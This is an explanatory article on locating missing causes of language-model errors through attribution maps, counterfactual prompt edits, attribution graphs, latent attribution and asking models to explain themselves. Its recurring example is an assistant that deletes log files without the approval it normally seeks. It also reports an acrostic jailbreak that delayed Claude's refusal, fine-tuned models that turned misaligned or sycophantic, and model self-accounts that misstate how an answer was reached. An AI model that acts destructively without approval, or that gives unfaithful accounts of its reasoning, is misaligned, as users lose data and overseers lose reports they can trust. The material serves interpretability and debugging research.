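The highest-scoring sentence helped considerably, and the attribution scores seem to have contributed, since a randomly chosen sentence added only 4.5 points for Llama-3-8B. The highest-scoring word barely helped. A single word such as "Arthur" doesn't tell the reader much without its context, which is one reason to colour a prompt by sentence.

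But the gain may have little to do with understanding the model. The prompts printed in the paper don't include the passage, so quoting a sentence also gave GPT-5-mini some of the text it needed to answer the second question. This would explain why a random sentence helped at all, and perhaps why a fluent paraphrase, which can leave out details, helped so little. A sentence that was important for the first answer may also be more informative than a random one. To separate these effects, the researchers could give GPT-5-mini the whole passage in every condition and mark the important sentence instead of quoting it.

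The size of the gain also depended on the reader. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the reader, the top sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama-3-8B. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions resemble a person's. The study gives some hope that attributions can help a reader predict a model, but only weak evidence that they would help the user with the log files foresee the assistant's next mistake.

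### Better methods and better questions

Methods have improved since many of these tests. AttnLRP did better than the plain gradient in Tan and colleagues' masking test, and ABO had the highest hit ratios in every password test. The poor results of integrated gradients on loan data don't justify rejecting either method.

Comparisons between methods also need care, because the tests have faults. Huang and Chan examine two common tests that use a token's score as the probability of keeping or removing it. The first measures whether keeping the important words preserves the output, and the second measures whether removing them changes it. A method with higher scores overall seems more faithful on both tests, because it keeps more of the prompt in the first and removes more of it in the second.

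Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method has the same average score. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.5, into 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. With this correction, their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. So a claim that one method is more faithful than another needs to specify the test.

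Some of the failures come from using a method to find out something it doesn't measure. Integrated gradients, for example, aren't meant to predict the effect of a small change at the input. A user who wants to know whether the assistant would have asked for approval without a particular sentence needs occlusion rather than a Shapley value. The Shapley value also includes the sentence's effect in many shorter prompts, which are irrelevant to the user's question.

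This defence has limits because people do use SHAP scores to decide which features have no effect, as the cancer study did, and software that displays the scores rarely warns them against it. The password test also used the methods for exactly their intended purpose, and they still spread most of their scores over text unrelated to the password.

Before concluding anything from a map without a clear highlight, a user can test the method on a similar prompt. Suppose an assistant normally asks for approval before deleting files, but deletes them at once when the user adds "Finish without interrupting me." That sentence is a known cause, so the map of the new prompt should highlight it. If it doesn't, a blank map is no reason to think that something is missing. If it does, a blank map is stronger but still limited evidence of that, because a blunt sentence in a short prompt is easier to find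 than an ambiguous one on page ten of a long prompt.

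## How can a missing cause be found by changing the input?

A map without a clear highlight can at most suggest that the prompt lacks something. To find out what is missing, someone has to make a counterfactual edit, which means changing the input and rerunning the model to see whether its behaviour changes. An edit can add words that were never in the prompt, so it can test a missing cue directly, though deciding what to add is the hard part.

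### Pertinent negatives

When the input has a fixed set of features, a computer can search for an addition that would change the classification. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrow an idea from medicine in *Explanations based on the Missing*. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up sputum, a doctor will probably diagnose flu. Chills and sputum are pertinent negatives here, features whose absence is necessary for the classification.

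For an input x₀, the method looks for a small addition δ that changes the model's classification. It does this by minimising a sum of penalties:

> c × f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²
>
> f(δ) = max(score of the original class − best score of any other class, −κ)

Both scores in f are for the edited input, x₀ + δ, so the first penalty falls as another class's score catches up with the original class's score. The next two penalties, the sum of the absolute changes and the sum of their squares, keep the addition small and limited to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce typical inputs. It reproduces unusual inputs badly, so the last penalty discourages edited inputs that look unlike real data. The numbers c, β and γ set the penalties' relative weights, and κ sets how far the other class's score must exceed the original's. The search may add to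 the input but not remove anything from it.

We can try this on the version of the log files request that is a row in a table. The columns for "Delete" and "The disk is almost full" are already 1, so the search can change only the empty column for "Ask before deleting". If it adds δ there, the earlier formulas give a logit of 7 − δ for deleting and 4 + 3δ for asking. With κ = 0 and no autoencoder, f is 3 − 4δ until the two logits meet at δ = 0.75, and any larger addition makes the assistant ask. Attribution with an empty baseline gave this column a score of 0. The search finds it without anyone suspecting the line, although someone still had to include the column. (Three quarters of a sentence doesn't exist, so in practice the user would round up to the whole line.)

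Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. For one image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. For a 4, it was a horizontal line that would have made it a 9. These additions explain correct answers, but the same search could also be used to explain an error. If someone wrote a 5 with a top stroke too faint for the network to detect, and the network read it as a 3, the missing cue would be the line at the top.

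They also applied the method to a company's invoices, which a network had rated as low, medium or high risk. For one high-risk invoice, it found that the vendor wasn't registered with the company and had no business identification number. Experts who reviewed 45 invoices accepted about 95 per cent of the pertinent negatives. For one medium-risk invoice, though, the method found an addition that would have made it high risk, because this took a smaller change than making it low risk. To find out why the invoice wasn't low risk, a user would have to restrict the search to that class, just as a user of contrastive attribution has to choose a foil.

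Every pertinent negative in these tests changed the classification, which is unsurprising because the search keeps only additions that do so.

### Why photographs and prompts are harder

The digits are bright strokes on a black background. A pixel with the value 0 is therefore empty, and making it brighter adds something. In a photograph, every pixel already shows something. To add a stop sign to a picture of a street, a program has to paint over the wall or sky behind it, so there is no clear difference between adding and replacing.

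Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value in a colour image as blank, but they didn't test this on photographs. In a picture of a dog on a lawn, green might then count as blank and a patch of bare earth as something added. That could be reasonable for this picture, but in a picture of a ploughed field the same rule would count the earth as blank and the grass as added.

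The search could also find a change that alters the label without adding anything a person would recognise. The method is closely related to adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that fool a classifier. The autoencoder is meant to prevent such changes, but it has to learn what realistic images look like, which is much harder for street scenes than for digits.

A prompt also has no blank value to put in place of a word, so researchers who edit prompts either have a person or another language model propose the edits, or use only the words already there.

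### Searches that only remove

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) limits the search to words or sentences already in the prompt. The method runs a prompt several times and uses a classifier to score each output for a characteristic such as toxicity or negative sentiment. If the combined score is above a chosen threshold, the method masks one word at a time with underscores and runs each new prompt several times. A word counts as an explanation if masking it brings the score below the threshold. The method then masks combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest combinations. For "Create a horrible short story about a dog", the explanation was "horrible", because masking it made the average sentiment positive.

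Repeated runs are better than comparing two single answers, but the method can't find a missing cue. In the toy model, the assistant stops deleting files only when the method masks both phrases. This removes the user's request and doesn't show the user what to write next time. The method could mask 262,143 combinations of the prompt's 18 words, but none of the resulting prompts contains the line "Ask before deleting".

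Goethals and colleagues mention replacing words as an alternative to masking them. In one follow-up, they replaced 20 politically loaded words with synonyms in headlines that often led a model to write right-leaning news stories. The share of right-leaning stories fell from 49.8 to 31.4 per cent. A replacement could introduce a missing cue, but a synonym is unlikely to add a new instruction because it is meant to keep the meaning the same.

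They also acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to default behaviour. If a model tends towards the same answer whatever the prompt contains, the search finds no explanation, and they suggest that the cause is then in the system rather than the wording of the prompt. That conclusion would be risky when a cue is missing, because the models that Ye and colleagues trained used the verb rule by default, but adding one example to the prompt usually corrected the answer.

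### An automated investigator

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) presented Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits (CHIVE), a procedure in which one language model investigates another. The investigator can add, remove or reword anything in a prompt.

The procedure has four steps: sample, screen, investigate and verify. First, the model under study gives 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. The investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, which stays the same so that the rates remain comparable.

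In the third step, the investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number. Called with 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The table lists some of the other edits.

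| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3 |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20 |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57 |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93 |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73 |
| Add an instruction to find bugs | 43 |

The investigator concluded that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma, and the experiments support this well. Those names were in the input, so a saliency map could have highlighted them, but nobody computed one.

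The last two edits add text. Adding a comment that explained the parameters lowered the error rate by only about 13 percentage points, so the lack of one was at most a small part of the problem. A programmer might well have pointed to it before seeing the results. Adding an instruction to find bugs halved the error rate, which someone looking for a line to add would count as a partial success. The investigator had added the instruction to test whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to seem helpful, and rejected that hypothesis because the error persisted.

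In another case, a user asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot with. Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The investigator added to the prompt that the chatbot must "respond to user questions in natural language", but the recommendation didn't change. These few examples can't show how often missing cues cause errors, but they show that adding a plausible cue may not fix the error.

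In a third case, the error could be blamed on something missing from the input or something present in it. A model invented a file name for a tool call when the user had attached no file and the system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Supplying the file would presumably have prevented the invention too, but which fix is better depends on whether users can be expected to attach a file every time.

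### Can a tool predict what an edit will do?

Sometimes nobody can run a clean experiment, for example when the question is whether a model suspected it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used their results to check whether tools that read a model's activations help predict the effect of an edit. A second language model read the original exchange and a description of the edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. It could also consult one of three tools: an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into labelled features.

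The table covers 1,294 edits to Gemma prompts. Each number is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to an edit that worked than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
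| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions noticeably worse. The tools' output usually described the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit for only 3 of the 479 edits that worked.

Saliency maps weren't among the tools. They score the influence of words on an output, which is closer to what the predictor had to estimate, so they might do better. A map of the original script could help predict the effect of renaming "max", but it would be less useful for predicting the effect of adding a comment, because the new comment has no score in that map.

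In a summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that causal claims based on such tools should count only as suggestive evidence, and that an experiment should ideally confirm them. They add that most of the behaviours they tested were fairly simple. The user with the log files can run the assistant again, so an experiment is the better choice.

### Edits that shouldn't matter

An error may disappear after an edit for reasons that have little to do with the edit's meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant. The model changed 14.9 per cent of its answers when they swapped the gender, and 14.1 per cent when they instead paraphrased one sentence, changing about as many tokens. The difference was not statistically significant, so the changes after the gender swap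 may not reflect gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4 per cent after the gender swap and 6.0 per cent after the paraphrase.

Larger edits have larger effects. In a test with 100 patient descriptions, the model had to say whether each patient could manage at home. Harmless paraphrases that changed 5 per cent of the tokens flipped 6 per cent of the answers, and those that changed 60 per cent flipped 14 per cent. A control should therefore change about as much text as the edit it is compared with.

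Yang, Levy and colleagues then repeated a study that had reported that a patient's gender and style of writing affected medical advice. Only 5 of their 120 tests found an effect significantly larger than that of a matched paraphrase. All five concerned colourful language and the smaller of two models.

They also tried a simpler control, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." On the question about managing at home, colourful language flipped 26 percentage points more answers than this sentence did, but only 17 points more than a matched paraphrase. The effect looked larger against the added sentence because that sentence changed less text than the paraphrase did. Running the same prompt repeatedly was an even weaker control. In 14 of 24 comparisons, an edit changed answers more than repeated runs did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change significantly more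 answers than a paraphrase.

Gender could still have an effect that these tests missed, because many of them used only 100 cases, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which makes the comparison too strict. The method does detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers.

The same caution applies to masking. For one headline about a challenge to a debate, Goethals and colleagues found that a model wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Masking any one of five words, including "to", reduced this to 0 or 1. It seems unlikely that "to" made the stories right-leaning. A gap almost anywhere in the headline may have been enough to change how the model continued it.

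### Investigating the log files

Suppose the user with the log files now wants to find out what the prompt lacked. (The results here are invented.) Every run may delete files, so the user needs a copy of the server. The user also needs the exact input the assistant received, which after a long session may be a compacted version of what the user wrote. As in CHIVE, the user fixes a yes/no question in advance: did the assistant issue a delete command before the user approved it? A script can answer this from the record of commands.

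The user first runs the original prompt 30 times, and the assistant deletes without asking in 27 runs. This step is needed because if the error occurred in only 6 of 30 runs, a single new run would avoid it 80 per cent of the time, even if the added line did nothing.

Next, the user needs lines to try, and similar prompts that succeeded are a good place to look. For example, a colleague may have told the same assistant to clear a downloads folder, and it asked first. If the colleague's prompt contained "Ask before deleting", that line is an obvious candidate, and non-target attribution on that prompt might single it out. The task specification may also contain facts the assistant needed, such as how long the company must keep its logs or whether the folder has a backup. If the session was compacted, the user should compare the original messages with the compacted version.

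A language model can also suggest possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes of each. Researchers had already explained these behaviours using a natural-language autoencoder. For every behaviour, the cause they had found was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. But none of the four causes was a line missing from a prompt, so models may be worse at guessing missing lines.

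The user tries each line 30 times at the end of the prompt. Two of the lines are controls. "Tuesdays are quiet" is irrelevant and has the same number of words as "Ask before deleting", and ideally it would also have the same number of tokens. "Summarise after deleting" is another instruction about deletion, but it doesn't ask for approval.

| Line added | Runs that deleted without asking |
|---|---|
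| None | 27 of 30 |
| "Tuesdays are quiet." | 26 of 30 |
| "Summarise after deleting." | 24 of 30 |
| "No backup exists." | 15 of 30 |
| "Ask before deleting." | 2 of 30 |
| "Reply only: Shall I delete them?" | 0 of 30 |

The effect of a line is best measured against the irrelevant sentence:

> effect = error rate with the irrelevant sentence − error rate with the line

For "Ask before deleting", the difference is 26/30 − 2/30, or 80 percentage points, which is far too large to be due to chance. For "No backup exists", it is 37 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 15 to 58. This line probably helps, but the user would need more runs to know how much. The result for "Summarise after deleting" is too close to the result for the irrelevant sentence to show any effect.

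The last line in the table has the best result, but it gives the assistant the exact reply. The user can expose this by adding the same lines to other requests. If the user asks how much disk space is left, an assistant told to ask before deleting can still answer, but one told to reply only "Shall I delete them?" can't. The user should also approve the deletion in each run and check that the assistant then deletes the right files, a test that "Stop" would fail.

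"Ask before deleting" passes both checks, but it states the desired behaviour outright. Its success shows that the assistant follows the instruction, but explains little about why it didn't ask without one. "No backup exists" doesn't mention asking, so when it works, the assistant has used a fact about the situation to decide that it should ask. This suggests that it lacked this fact before. The runs alone can't show which missing statement counts as the cause, because that also depends on what the user could reasonably have been expected to write.

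A different wording is also worth testing, such as "Check with me before you remove anything". If it works about as well as the original, the request for approval probably matters more than the exact words.

The more candidates a user tests, the more likely it is that one will seem to work by chance. If an error occurs in half of all runs and the user tries 20 useless lines, with 30 runs each, the line with the fewest errors will typically have about 10. The user should therefore test the best line again with new runs and ignore the old ones.

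Testing one line at a time can also miss cues that work only together. In the toy model, suppose that two lines each lower E by 2. Either one alone reduces E from 3 to 1, so the assistant still deletes the files, but both together reduce E to −1, and it asks. Testing all 190 pairs of 20 candidate lines would take 5,700 runs at 30 runs per pair, so the user would probably start by pairing lines that each reduced the error rate a little on their own.

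If no line on the list works, the assistant's training may have made it delete first under almost any wording, or the right line may not be on the list. Running the same prompts again can't show which explanation is correct, so the user has to look for new candidates or examine the model itself.

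## Can the model's internals or its own account reveal a missing cause?

If none of the lines on the user's list stops the assistant from deleting the log files, someone with access to the model's weights can examine the computation between the prompt and the output. Anyone can also ask the assistant what was missing from the prompt. Neither approach is limited to the words in the prompt.

### Graphs of active features

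A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to describe a model's activity as a set of features. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as Michael Jordan or a harmful request. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built sets of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. With the largest set, an average of 235 features are active at each token.

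From the active features they draw an attribution graph, which traces how one prompt led to one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the logits, and "error nodes" for activity that the features don't capture. Each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another or subtracts from it:

> edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. If the activation is 3 and the connection strength is 0.5, the edge weight is 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of the edge weights leading into it, and the feature is active only if that total passes a threshold. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph for a smaller model has one path from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from Jordan's name to basketball.

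An edge is an activation multiplied by a rate of change, much like gradient times input, and it has the same problem with zeros. If feature s is inactive, aₛ is 0, so all its outgoing edges are 0 and the graph leaves the feature out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that by default their graphs can't explain why a feature stayed off. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which applies such graphs to a model's written reasoning, also includes only features with an activation above zero.

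The graphs also take the model's attention as given and don't explain it. When Claude correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to the letter B in front of the right option, but not to what made that option right. If an assistant overlooked an instruction because it gave the instruction little attention, a graph could miss that cause too.

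### When the explanation is a feature that stayed off

Claude's invented answers are an example of an error that involves an inactive feature. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude declines to answer by default because a group of "can't answer" features is normally active. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar names, suppress that group. Claude therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess.

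The same thing can happen without any interference. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names were weakly active, and the researchers suggest that these suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the familiar-name features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. An ordinary graph of the wrong answer would have no node for "can't answer", although the inactivity of those features is a large part of the explanation.

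*Do I Know This Entity?* provides separate evidence for this mechanism. It reports directions in a model's activations that track whether the model recognises a name. It also shows that changing these directions can make the model refuse questions about known names or invent facts about unknown ones. The account of Claude is still incomplete, because the researchers often had to push features far beyond their natural levels to change its answers.

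In the Karpathy case, though, nothing was obviously missing from the prompt. His name, which was in the prompt, kept the "can't answer" features off, and a saliency map could have highlighted it. So a feature staying off doesn't necessarily mean the prompt lacked a cue.

Suppose an assistant has a feature for "ask for approval" that becomes active when its input exceeds 1. The command to delete adds 1.5, but "Finish without interrupting me" subtracts 2, so the total is −0.5. In a second assistant, the command adds only 0.6 and nothing subtracts from it. The feature stays off in both, so neither graph includes it. If researchers add it to both graphs, the first shows a strong negative edge from a sentence the user can remove. The second shows that the input fell short by 0.4, but not the missing prompt line that could have made up the difference.

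*DifFRACT* (2026), which draws attribution graphs for an image-generation model, similarly distinguishes active suppression from an absence of activation. A suppressor is active, so a graph can include it.

### Which inactive feature?

There are tens of millions of inactive features, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to add. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Jordan and one about Batkin, and looked at the features active in at least one of the two. For the log files, the second prompt could be the colleague's request about the downloads folder, where the assistant asked first.

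They also propose switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. This would find "ask for approval" in the first assistant above, where a suppressor keeps it inactive, but not in the second, which has no suppressor to switch off.

The connection strengths could help there, since wₛₜ exists whether or not feature s is active. If a list of the features with the strongest positive connections to "ask for approval" included "there is no backup", the user would have a new line to try. But many strong connections have no effect because they join features that never occur together in real text. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by checking how often two features are active together, but warn that this misses connections through which one feature keeps another off. They had some success with these connections in arithmetic but found most of them hard to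 understand.

One of Anthropic's examples comes close to finding a missing cause inside the model. A user had hidden the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asked how to make one. Claude spelled out the word and began to answer before it refused. The attribution graph for the start of the answer showed copying and grammar, but not why the features for refusing had stayed off. The researchers compared it with the graph for a direct request, in which features for "making a bomb" had helped to trigger a refusal. They then activated one of these features on the word Claude had just spelled out, at ten times the level it reached later, which could make Claude refuse immediately. This was a counterfactual edit to the model's activations instead of its prompt, and the researchers got the idea for it from the direct request.

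### Two answers to the same prompt

An assistant that deletes the files in 27 of 30 runs may ask for approval in the other three. The prompt is the same each time, so a comparison of the two kinds of answer might reveal what tips the balance. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, developed a method for this at OpenAI. It scores a sparse autoencoder's features, which they call latents. For each latent and each token of the prompt, they compute:

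> score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the list of activations at that token, ā is their average over many other prompts, and d is the latent's direction in these activations. The gradient of the log-loss is g, and the log-loss falls as the answer becomes more probable. The researchers compute the scores for the bad answer and the good one, subtract, and average the differences over many pairs of answers.

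They tried this on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first and 148 for the second. To check the results, they strengthened or weakened the 100 highest-scoring latents and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More of these latents changed the behaviour than in a comparison group of 100, chosen because their activations differed most between the faulty model and a sound one. The same latent scored highest in both cases. It seemed to represent provocative language, and strengthening it in a sound model increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsements by 40 per cent.

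But comparing the answers doesn't by itself recover what the prompt lacked. A model processes the prompt before it writes the answer, so a is the same for both answers and only the gradients differ. If a latent is at its average level, the second factor is 0 for both answers, so the difference between their scores is also 0.

A missing cue can still get a score if the latent's value is compared with its average, as it did earlier with a baseline of past requests. Suppose a latent for "the user wants to be consulted" has a value of 0 on the log files prompt and 0.1 on average. Each unit of it raises the log-loss of deleting by 2 and lowers the log-loss of asking by 3. The score is −2 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.2 for deleting and 3 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.3 for asking. The difference is 0.5, which is positive, so the latent's low value favoured deleting over asking. But most latents are inactive on most prompts,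 so an inactive one will usually be near its average and score close to 0.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that using the gradient alone would find latents that could cause an answer, rather than those that did. That may be what a user needs when looking for a missing cue. An unwritten sentence has no tokens in the prompt, but every latent has a direction at every token, even when it is inactive, so the gradient can rank concepts that the prompt doesn't mention. Someone would still have to turn the highest-ranking concepts into sentences and test them, particularly since activation-reading tools didn't help language models predict the effects of edits in the study by Karvonen and colleagues.

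### Where an added line takes effect

Once the user has a candidate line, researchers can study where in the model it has its effect. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compute next-token probabilities for one fixed response under two prompts, one with an added line and one without. They then train a small network to adjust the model's activations under one prompt so that the probabilities match those under the other. They use integrated gradients to identify which adjustments matter most.

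The prompts described ethical dilemmas, and an added line suggested that the author was in the wrong. The line reduced a Gemma model's accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent and a DeepSeek model's from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent. Much of its influence passed through the words of the question and through spaces, line breaks and punctuation. In Gemma, 29.5 per cent of the indents scored in the top 5 per cent of tokens. So a highlighted space or comma can carry some of the line's influence, but the highlight doesn't show what information the model stored there.

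The method can't start without the line, and for the DeepSeek model the adjustments reproduced less than half of the line's effect. The results also give a reason to distrust written reasoning. In 500 responses to prompts with the suggestion, the researchers found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that explicitly mentioned it.

### Weights and training data

If the assistant would delete first under almost any wording, the cause may lie in its weights. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, applied the idea of a saliency map to the weights of image classifiers. They take the gradient of the loss for the correct label with respect to each weight, and average its size over each filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern. Some filters score high on every image, so they standardise the result:

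> standardised score = (score on this image − average score) / standard deviation

A filter that scores 0.6 here, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, is 4 standard deviations above its average. A filter that scores 2.0, with an average of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, is only 0.2 standard deviations above its average, although its raw score is higher.

In tests on misclassified photographs, switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters reduced the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for random filters. This supports the scores, but even the best setting, switching off about 30 filters, corrected only 12 per cent of the errors. A high score means that a small change to the filter's weights would help, but the fault may have arisen elsewhere.

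Levin and colleagues also used the scores to group errors. They looked for photographs with similar scores and found a group of beagles labelled as basset hounds and basset hounds labelled as beagles. The two breeds differ mainly in leg length, and in these photographs the legs were out of the frame or the dog was photographed from above. A map of any one photograph could score only the visible parts of the dog, but a person who saw several together could notice that none showed the legs clearly. Nobody tested whether showing the legs would have corrected the labels. A developer could similarly group prompts on which an assistant fails in the same way and look for a line that is missing from all of them.

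Training-data attribution scores each training example by how much the output would change if the developers had trained the model without it. It could identify demonstrations in which an assistant finished its tasks without asking. But if the problem was that no demonstration showed an assistant asking before it deleted something, the missing demonstrations would have no score, just as a missing line has none. To test that explanation, the developers would have to write such demonstrations and retrain the model.

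### Asking whether something is missing

Asking the model takes much less work. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested how well ten models that accept text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, can judge the effect of an input they haven't received. In one task, a model saw either the plot summary or the poster of a film and had to name the film's genres. It also had to predict the answer it would give with both inputs and say whether the evidence it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the other input and compared the model's new answer with its earlier responses.

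The table gives medians over 20 combinations of model and withheld input. The last column is the share of changed answers for which the model had called its evidence insufficient.

| Task | Predicted to change (%) | Actually changed (%) | Changes flagged in advance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from plot or poster | 9.6 | 70.1 | 13.9 |
| Parity of a function, from text or image | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
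| Maximum flow in a network, from text or image | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 |
| Driving questions, from half of the camera views | 1.8 | 28.7 | 58.6 |

The first two columns exaggerate the failure. Suppose a model given only the plot answers "drama". With the poster, it would have a 40 per cent chance of still answering "drama" and a 20 per cent chance of each of three other answers. The best guess for its answer with the poster is "drama", which counts as predicting no change, even though the answer would change 60 per cent of the time. A model that always made the best possible guess about its own answers could therefore have a predicted rate of 0.

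The question about sufficient evidence avoids this problem, but the results are still poor for films. When the models called their evidence insufficient, their answers changed in 77.6 per cent of cases, only slightly more than the 70.1 per cent for all films. They did much better on the driving questions, where the figures were 100 and 28.7 per cent, though there were only 55 questions. In the two middle tasks, the text and the image contained the same information, so it was reasonable to call one of them sufficient. The answers changed because the models didn't read both equally well.

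The wording of the prompts also affected the predictions. The prompts told the models that they could repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this remark for two models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent. Across all the alternative wordings, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons.

These models had an advantage over an assistant with an incomplete prompt because the question told them what was missing. A model that isn't told may not notice the gap. Javadov and colleagues cite work by Asadi and colleagues in which models described images that nobody had supplied. They also cite more encouraging work by Mayne and colleagues, who found that a model's explanations help predict its behaviour on related inputs.

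### Asking the model for the edit

The user could also ask the assistant to rewrite the prompt into one that would have made the assistant ask for approval. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested this ability in seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its answer would change to a given target, and then answered the new version.

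In one problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. A Llama model correctly answered 16. Asked to make the answer 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model itself answered 26. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

When the models simply had to rewrite the question and then answer it in a new conversation, they reached the target answer in 0 to 13 per cent of the maths problems. For film reviews, where they had to reverse the verdict, they succeeded in 42 to 99 per cent of cases. The maths result may reflect the models' arithmetic more than their self-knowledge, and newer models would probably do better. When the earlier conversation stayed in the context, success in maths rose to 17 to 86 per cent, so a model can seem to confirm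 its own explanation merely because it has just read the target answer.

Another experiment tested whether models can find a small edit that changes their own prediction. Seven models made predictions from rows of data, such as the details of a house, and then edited a row to change the prediction. Without further instructions they nearly always succeeded, but often by changing far more than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little to alter the prediction. An assistant that proposes "Reply only: Shall I delete them?" for the log files prompt would be changing far more than necessary.

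A fluent account can also be wrong about what the model did. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the standard school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written text but developed its own way of doing it. Similarly, an assistant could say it deleted the files because nobody had told it to ask, when it is only repeating what people often say after a mistake. The user can still add the assistant's suggestions to the list of candidate lines, but should test each one in a new conversation that doesn't contain its explanation.
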